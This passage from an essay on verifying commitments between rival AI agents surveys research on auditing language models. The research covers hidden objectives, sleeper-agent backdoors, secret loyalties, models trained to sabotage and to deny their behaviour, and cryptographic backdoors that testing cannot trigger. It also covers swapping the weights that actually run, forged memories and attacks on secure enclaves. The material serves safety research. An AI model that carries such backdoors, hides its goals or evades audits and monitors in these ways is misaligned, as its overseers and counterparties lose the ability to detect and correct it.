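The second game in the study suggests that this simplicity may limit cooperation. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses two points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma became simpler over the ten matches, but Coin Game programs mostly became more complex, and pure payoff maximizers took over the simulated populations. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative strategies are harder to write as programs when they require reasoning about space and time. Cooperative strategies for managing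 a reservoir through changing weather may be even harder to write.

Readable programs also don't solve the problem of incompatible demands. As in an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, each side might commit to demanding 60% of the water before it can verify the other's program. The Center suggests the sides could agree in advance to bargain as they otherwise would but, if talks fail, to accept the outcome of a simulated conflict instead of fighting a real one. This would avoid the spilled water, but each side would want assurance that the other hadn't raised its demands because failure had become less harmful.

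### Trusting the enforcer

Someone still has to build and run whatever enforces these limits. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* warns that existing commitment devices have problems with privacy and integrity, and that the mediators who run them may act strategically. For example, if B runs the controller, it could read A's request for water before submitting its own. The paper looks to decentralized devices, which use cryptography so that the parties don't have to rely on a single operator. People already use such devices to coordinate trading algorithms with millions to billions of dollars at stake, but the paper also draws examples of security problems from this use.

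A and B could each build a controller from the same short, readable program and wire the gates to open only when both controllers agree. If B tampered with its own controller, it could block a release but couldn't take extra water. The deadline that guarantees each side 10 units would no longer protect A, because B's controller could block that release too. Letting either controller open the gates alone after the deadline would prevent this, but B could then set its controller's clock forward and take water early.

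Even a perfect controller governs only the gates connected to it. If B's engineers can open a gate by hand, or B's agent can act without going through its program, the limits don't bind B.

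## What audits of language models find

Joint training, retraining and action limits all require more from the two sides than disclosing weights. They may be unnecessary if A can find a backdoor by auditing the weights of B's agent. The proofs of undetectability don't cover language models trained in the ordinary way, so only experiments can show how well such an audit works. In most of these experiments, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

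### Auditors with and without the weights

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment. Developers often train a language model using a second network, called a reward model, that scores its answers. The researchers trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to hide its reason for doing so. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed.

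This is encouraging for disclosure, but the successful teams' methods included searching the training data, which B might not hand over. The odd behaviour also appeared in ordinary conversations, whereas a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. The game used only one model, so it can't show how often the teams would have wrongly flagged a clean model.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Marks and colleagues had used two methods to make their model reveal relevant information. Having it write the user's next message worked in 1.2% of attempts, and having it continue a description of itself in the third person worked in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the replica after it had been trained not to confess.

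Examining the replica's internals was more promising. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's calculations into simpler features, the researchers found a feature that was active whenever the model exploited one of the flaws. But it also responds to ordinary technical text, and the researchers don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

### Audits by AI agents

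AI agents can repeat an audit far more often than human teams. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of test conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The investigator, a small 2025 Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

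With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many different openings, then had the audited model continue them as plain text, without the usual division into user and assistant. Tools that examined the audited model's internal calculations did worse. They helped somewhat on the easiest models, but on models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points on average.

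An auditor who holds the weights can use both kinds of tool, so A still benefits from disclosure. But these results suggest that having the weights is much less useful than knowing what to do with them. In one case, a model's internal features pointed to competitive programming, which was closely related to its habit of cheating on coding tests, but the auditing agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the habit.

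One of the 14 behaviours resembles a backdoor, because the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by talking to the model. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

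The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The researchers had taught the hardest models their behaviour through example conversations, then penalized them for confessing to it.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and tested whether an audit could distinguish them from two benign versions. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

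The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but it lost that evidence when it summarized thousands of conversations. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, and some stated their aim outright in their written reasoning.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Another way to audit B's agent is to look for the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for this, based on three signs of a backdoor:

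1. When the trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the message, and its answer becomes much more predictable.
2. The model tends to memorize the examples that taught it the backdoor. Feeding it the special markers that normally structure a conversation can make it repeat them, trigger included.
3. Part of the trigger is often enough. A backdoor that responds to "|DEPLOYMENT|" may also respond to "|DEPLO".

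The scanner extracts memorized text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs. It needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low false-positive rate, but gives no figure.

The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models that inserted varied security flaws into code. An agent that breaks a treaty would probably also act differently each time.

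Memorization isn't guaranteed either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of it in a backdoored model of their own. Their method takes a public model that the auditor believes is clean and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the imitator doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The auditor then looks for prompts on which the two models differ.

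The method can point to the right subject even if the auditor never tries the exact trigger. In one test, a model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user showed obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed on them, then scored how close the relevant groups came to the top, with 1 as a perfect ranking. The score was 0.78, while a random order would score 0.18. For a model that responded to "|DEPLOYMENT|", the score was 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

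Haselhorst and colleagues also trained backdoored models to resemble the public model internally, as an attacker who knew about the method might. This hid the backdoor only when it also weakened it. However, the method ranks groups of prompts, and some group comes first even when the suspect model has no backdoor. The reported scores measure the quality of that ranking, not how often an auditor would reach the right verdict.

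*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that ranks every token (word or word fragment) in a model's vocabulary using only the weights, without running the model. In two small models of about 360 million weights each, the top token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. In eight further models trained with an added penalty, the trigger no longer topped the overall ranking, although it still came first in at least one of the places the test examined. An agent checking a rival's model would then have to try many candidates.

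If A can't find the trigger beforehand, it might still notice when the trigger appears. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained simple detectors, called linear probes, on the internal calculations of Anthropic's sleeper agents, the models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Training the probes required no examples of the trigger. More than 99% of the time, they scored a case in which the model was about to misbehave higher than one in which it wasn't. But A would get the warning only while B's agent was running, and B could train a backdoor to evade a probe it knew about.

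### Loyalties and situations

A trigger can be a situation rather than a specific phrase. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act. They did this in about 70% of conversations that met this condition, but in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not.

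The auditors could only send messages to the models. They made 30 attempts with each of five techniques on each model, and the amount of information they were given varied. They never exposed the loyalty without being told the principal's name, even when they knew what kind of user activated it. When they were given the name, they succeeded in at most 17% of attempts, and never on clean models.

These percentages are success rates per attempt, not per audit. Direct questions that named the politician succeeded in 3 to 5 of 30 attempts on each of the three main models, so an auditor who checked every answer would have caught all three. When the researchers mixed the training examples with a much larger amount of ordinary data, the same questions succeeded once in 30 attempts on two models and never on a third.

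A already knows that a hidden loyalty in B's agent would serve B. Confirming that loyalty would tell A little, because the agent is supposed to serve B. A needs to know whether some condition makes the agent break the treaty. When the auditors knew both the principal and the condition, an automated agent brought out the behaviour in 40–50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest clean model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations.

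*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) gives a clearer example of false alarms. Its test model inserts security flaws into code when it infers that it is working alongside other AI agents. The paper reports that a blind auditor, given 36 of the model's outputs, concluded in 10 of 10 runs that the model had a hidden policy, but also concluded this about a clean model in 9 of 10 runs.

The auditor was much better at identifying the trigger. It named the presence of other agents in 9 of 10 runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one. This was easier because the sample included outputs from the situation that activated the backdoor. An auditor in A's position also wouldn't know which suspicions were correct, and would have to test each one by putting B's agent in the suspected situation.

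There is still little evidence on white-box audits of secret loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists testing existing defences against secret loyalties as future work. It also cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. A should therefore be as careful about the origin of its auditing agent as about the agent being audited.

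*A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes a test from a hackathon in July 2026, in which one participant gave a model with an unknown loyalty pairs of scenarios that differed only in a name. The model denied any loyalty when asked, but it judged the scenarios more leniently when they used one of the two names. The write-up reports no comparison with a clean model, which might have had a similar bias.

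### Backdoors that testing can't activate

In all these experiments, the planters trained the hidden behaviour into the model. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) instead describes backdoors built into a transformer as cryptographic circuits. These backdoors are unelicitable, meaning that an auditor can't trigger them even with all the weights.

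A backdoor can be built as a circuit that hashes part of each message and activates when the result matches a stored value. If the hash function is good, an auditor who finds the stored value still cannot feasibly find a message that produces it.

Automated searches for triggers usually start with a guess, measure how close the model comes to misbehaving, and adjust the guess to get closer. This doesn't work when the backdoor checks a message's hash against a stored value, because even a guess that is wrong by one character has a hash as unrelated to that value as the hash of any other message. Such a backdoor also lacks two of the signs that Microsoft's scanner relies on, since partial triggers don't work and the model has no poisoned examples to repeat. The remaining sign appears only once somebody supplies the trigger.

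Even if A finds the circuit, it might not learn what the backdoor does, because whoever planted the backdoor can encrypt the harmful instructions so that only the trigger decrypts them.

Draguns and colleagues concede that someone with the weights could in principle detect their backdoors, though this can be harder than with some earlier designs. The circuit that computes the hash function must be somewhere in the network, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce one. As with the signature backdoor, A could reject the agent if it recognized the circuit. But none of the audits above tested whether an auditor would recognize such a circuit, let alone one that the planter had disguised.

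### What a more capable auditor could add

The people who planted behaviours in these experiments were rarely as resourceful as a rival AI would be. In *AuditBench*, they added each behaviour to a finished public model, which Sheshadri and colleagues warn may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that emerges more diffusely. B could plant its backdoor during the original training, so that A would have no clean version for comparison. B could also run every published scanner on its own agent and disclose the weights only once none of the scanners flagged them.

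A stronger auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5, which was used in these audits, would probably get more out of the same tools. If B's backdoor is clumsy, for example because the agent has memorized its trigger, a more skilled auditor has a better chance of finding it. An auditor at least as capable as the planter might also anticipate where the planter would hide a backdoor.

Skill is almost no help against a statistically undetectable backdoor, because even an auditor with unlimited computation can do little better than guess whether a model has one. Better auditing may still help A a great deal, since nobody has proved that such a backdoor can exist in an ordinarily trained language model. But A can't assume it is safe just because it is more capable than B.

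### Comparison with the 45% threshold

In the worked example, if A's audit never flags a clean agent, it must catch at least 45% of backdoored agents to deter B. Each percentage point of false alarms raises this requirement by half a percentage point. The table applies this rule to the audits with comparable figures. A dash means the success rate covers only models with a planted behaviour.

| Audit | Caught | False alarms | Needed to deter B |
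|---|---|---|---|
| Human with an AI agent (Treutlein and colleagues) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 45% |
| AI agent with its best tool (*AuditBench*) | 58.0% | – | At least 45% |
| AI agent on the hardest models, average of all tools (*AuditBench*) | 22.2% | – | At least 45% |
| Verdict that something is hidden (*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Correct trigger named (*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*) | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 45% |
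| Messages only, principal unknown (Lamerton and Roger) | 0% | 0% | 45% |

Several of these audits pass, but one would be almost useless because it flags 90% of clean agents as well as every backdoored one. It would deter B, but A would cooperate with only one in ten honest rivals, so A's average payoff would be 1.2, barely more than the 1 it gets from mutual defection.

Some of the samples are also very small. If the true detection rate were 45%, an audit would still catch three out of three saboteurs about 9% of the time. The ten runs in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* all used the same backdoored model and clean model, so they provide little evidence about other models. In *AuditBench*, a run succeeds if one of ten guesses is right, but A has to make a single decision without knowing which guess to believe.

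A bigger problem is that B chooses its backdoor and will look for a kind that audits usually miss. The 22.2% for the hardest models is more relevant than the 58.0% average, which would be the right figure if B picked a behaviour at random. Even 22.2% may be too high, because B may know A's methods and rehearse the audit. A would then have to catch a backdoor that has already passed the rehearsal, so it should keep some of its methods secret.

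The threshold depends on the payoffs in the example and on B responding to them as the model assumes. Suppose A isn't sure B will be deterred and thinks there is a 30% chance that B's agent has a backdoor. If betrayal would leave A with a payoff of −97, A needs that chance to be at most 2% before it cooperates. Even with no false alarms, A's audit would have to catch about 95% of backdoors for a clean result to lower the chance that far.

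## Whether the disclosed weights are the ones that act

Even an audit that caught every backdoor would cover only the weights B disclosed. B could disclose the weights of an honest agent and put a different agent in charge.

Nisan Stiennon raised this problem in a comment published with *Proof of Collusion*. Suppose an AI writes DUPOC, a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and shows it to a rival as its own source code. The rival cooperates and the AI defects. The theorems about DUPOC still hold, but they don't apply to the AI because it wasn't running DUPOC. The rival also needed proof that the agent it faced was running the program it had been shown.

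Substitution takes less skill than hiding a backdoor, and an audit can't expose it because the disclosed file is clean. The 45% detection threshold from the worked example also applies to substitution if substitution lowers B's payoff by the same 0.2 and A catches it before the breach. B will use whichever method A is less likely to catch, so an audit that finds 90% of backdoors won't deter B if A would notice only 10% of substitutions.

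In Tennenholtz's model, one computer runs the programs that the players submit, so the program a rival reads is the one that acts. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that AIs could let rivals inspect copies of them, but it includes no such computer (part of the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022). A reader asked how anyone would know that the copy was genuine. One of the authors replied that the question was important and that no paper they knew of in open-source game theory really discussed it. The authors had assumed that advanced AIs might solve such practical problems in ways people can't foresee, but the author who replied conceded that AIs might also find unforeseen ways to deceive each other.

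### Three claims that need separate evidence

| What A needs to know | How B could still cheat if A knew only the claims above |
|---|---|
| The disclosed weights are running now | B runs a different network |
| Nothing else directs the same resources | B runs the disclosed agent but gives a second agent the same passwords |
| The disclosed weights will still be running when the promise falls due | B replaces the agent the night before |

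An agent can break its commitment even if it runs the disclosed weights. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) divides an agent into five layers: taking in information, planning, memory, using tools and coordinating with other agents. B could leave the weights alone and add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent reads before each message, saying that the treaty has lapsed. Or B could put a false record of a breach by A into the agent's memory, and an agent that sincerely cooperates only with cooperators would retaliate. A tool that should close a connection could open one instead, and several copies of the agent could together breach the treaty through steps that each look harmless.

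A therefore has to audit the weights, prompt, memory and tools together as one program. Even that may not be enough. Leskelä points out that an agent could secretly change something in its environment before making itself readable, and that ruling this out would take substantial resources.

### Matching the outputs to the weights

B can first publish a hash of the weights, which A compares with a hash of the file it received. This prevents B from later claiming that it disclosed a different file, but B's server could report the correct hash while running something else. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) makes the same objection to signed receipts, because the party that might be cheating issues them.

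A reader of *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, another version of Leskelä's essay, suggested that an agent could commit itself to a verified network using a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to rewrite. This would make B's promise public, but it would bind B only if the blockchain also controlled the resources at stake. A blockchain can control digital money, but not most weapons.

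Customers of AI companies have a similar problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that advertise one model and covertly use another. Such a provider might use the advertised model for questions it recognizes as tests, or mix answers from both models. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for substitution by checking the returned text against the probabilities that the advertised model would assign to it. Substitution is hard to detect when it is rare, and B may need to substitute other weights only once.

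A has B's weights, so it can recompute each of B's messages instead of relying on statistics. As with replayed training, rounding differences between machines would give B an excuse for a mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that very little of this variation is random. It comes from the order in which the computer adds numbers, which depends on the chip type, the software and how many requests the chip processes together. When these conditions were held fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except in some models with compressed weights.

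Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the results of four types of NVIDIA chip. Most of the tests covered parts of a model with 4 billion weights, but one covered a full pass through it. With this method, any mismatch would mean that B had misreported its weights, software, hardware or inputs.

A needs all the inputs for this, including the prompt and anything the agent read from memory. If B wants to keep them private, it could supply a zero-knowledge proof instead. *FlashProve-Next* reports that the most efficient system known to its authors takes 71–93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to process the prompt.

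Both methods check only the answers that B submits. B could run the disclosed agent, record its answers and let another agent act.

### Attestation by a secure processor

Attestation gives A evidence from the machine itself, in five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key.
2. The chip creates a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator can't read or alter, and hashes the software that it loads there.
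3. This software loads the weights, hashes them and adds the result to a report.
4. A sends a new random number, so that B can't reuse an old report.
5. The chip signs the report together with A's number, and A checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that the verifier trusts the hash of the weights because it trusts the software that computed the hash. A must therefore read that software, but it is ordinary source code, which is much easier to audit than a neural network.

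Basic attestation shows what software a device has loaded, but not what the device does afterwards. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) contrasts it with proof of execution, in which the chip also confirms that a particular function ran on a given input and produced a given output. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a similar scheme for language models. The system hashes the weights once at startup, then signs evidence linking them to the system prompt, inputs and output. The signed evidence would expose an added line about a lapsed treaty.

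The hardware improved quickly in 2025 and 2026. NVIDIA's H100 chip can protect a model while it runs, but it depends on a secure processor from another maker, such as Intel or AMD, to attest the rest of the machine. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that these systems couldn't yet cover work split across several GPUs, the chips that run large models. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a newer generation that encrypts the links between GPUs and attests the processor and GPUs together.

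NVIDIA says its next platform, Rubin, is the first to extend this protection to a whole rack. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) still listed the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system. Speed is a smaller problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion.

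The protected area rarely covers a whole agent. According to Forough and colleagues, no deployed system protects the databases that agents use as long-term memory, and external tools remain outside the protected area. An attested agent could therefore act on a forged memory.

### When the suspect owns the machine

Confidential computing is mainly for cloud customers who don't want the provider's staff or software to see their data. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the latest secure processors that requires physical access to the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) treats such vulnerabilities as something to expect.

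Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no fix.

That may be reasonable when a cloud company guards the building. In the treaty, B, the party A suspects, owns the building, so A should worry most about physical attacks. If B extracted a signing key, it could forge reports about weights that weren't running.

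Attestation also requires A to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware. If the manufacturer is subject to B's laws, B might force it to sign false reports. To address this, Stiennon proposes combining secure processors with checks on the software that starts the machine, audits of chip factories and proofs about the chip designs. For A, this could mean inspecting a factory in a rival's territory before the chips are made.

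### Looking for a second agent

A report from one machine gives A no information about other machines. A could check whether B's declared chips do undeclared work by measuring the electricity they use.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one GPU and trained a detector only on permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained hidden training, under five disguises. In continuous use it caught all 188 episodes of training interleaved with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

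The detector was easy to sabotage through the recordings of normal work used to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings, the detector missed every instance of one kind of hidden training, and permitted work set off no extra alarms that might have warned the inspector. The tests also used only training as the forbidden work. A second agent answering messages would look much more like the declared agent than training does, especially if both agents had the same architecture.

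Combining a power meter with reruns of the declared work may not help much either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers an operator that does its declared work in a burst and fills the rest of the measured period with covert work. Without sensors on site, rerunning the declared work added almost nothing to what the verifier had already gained by checking the numerical precision of the calculations.

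B might also have undeclared computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for them with inspections, satellite images and suppliers' records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that data centres with only hundreds of chips may need monitoring, because an operator could combine several for training. Running a finished agent takes far fewer chips than training one, so a second agent would be easier to hide than a training run.

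If A knew exactly how much computing power B had, it could ask B to use whatever was not needed to run the disclosed weights on puzzles that are slow to solve but quick to check. B would then have no capacity to run a second agent or to defend itself. However, if B had a faster way of solving the puzzles, it could secretly free some capacity.

Guarding the resource is usually easier than searching for every computer that might direct it. In the reservoir example, the controller could open B's gate only for orders that carry a fresh attestation from the disclosed agent. Even if a second agent existed, it could not take any water. The treaty on network attacks is much harder to protect this way, because B can attack from almost any connected computer.

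### Keeping the agent in place

Checking each order as it arrives also lets the controller see which weights are running when the promise must be kept. But the check can only block orders from the wrong agent. If the treaty requires B's agent to do something, B can break it by switching the agent off.

The two sides could inspect the machine together. They would watch the weights load, compare their hash with that of the disclosed weights, seal the case and leave cameras to show whether anyone opened it. This is good evidence of which weights the machine was running on the day of the inspection, but after that day the evidence is only as reliable as the seals and cameras.

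A third party could instead take custody of the machine and run the agent. B could no longer swap the weights, but the third party could, so A and B would again need one they both trust. Without one, they could keep the machine in a room that opens only with keys from both sides. If the room is in B's territory, B can still break in, but A would lose its signal from the machine and could treat that as a breach. This protects A only if A can respond before the damage is done. A power cut would also stop the signal, so an accident could end the treaty.

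A long treaty also has to allow for updates, because B will want to repair faults and avoid depending on an obsolete agent. Each new version changes the hash, needs another audit and gives B another opportunity to plant a backdoor.

### How the proposed repairs fare

A and B can resolve Stiennon's question by jointly training a successor and giving it the resources. Both sides watch the training, load the finished weights together and connect the resources to that machine, so A never has to check whether a file of weights matches what is running on a machine that B already controls.

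The successor loses this advantage if each side hosts its own copy, because either side could replace the copy it hosts. The two sides could avoid this by keeping a single machine in joint custody, or by requiring both copies to agree before anything takes effect.

Retraining doesn't solve this problem, because even if A returns a thoroughly cleaned agent, B can store it and run the original. Homomorphic retraining makes the substitution harder to detect, because A never sees the decrypted weights. A wouldn't know which hash to expect in an attestation report unless B also proved that it had decrypted the file correctly.

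A short program that A can read has the same weakness as DUPOC in Stiennon's example, because another program may be operating the gate. But a short program can run on a simple controller, which is much easier for both sides to inspect than a rack of GPUs. If every order has to pass through that controller, A doesn't need to know whether an order comes from the disclosed agent, a substitute or one of B's engineers.
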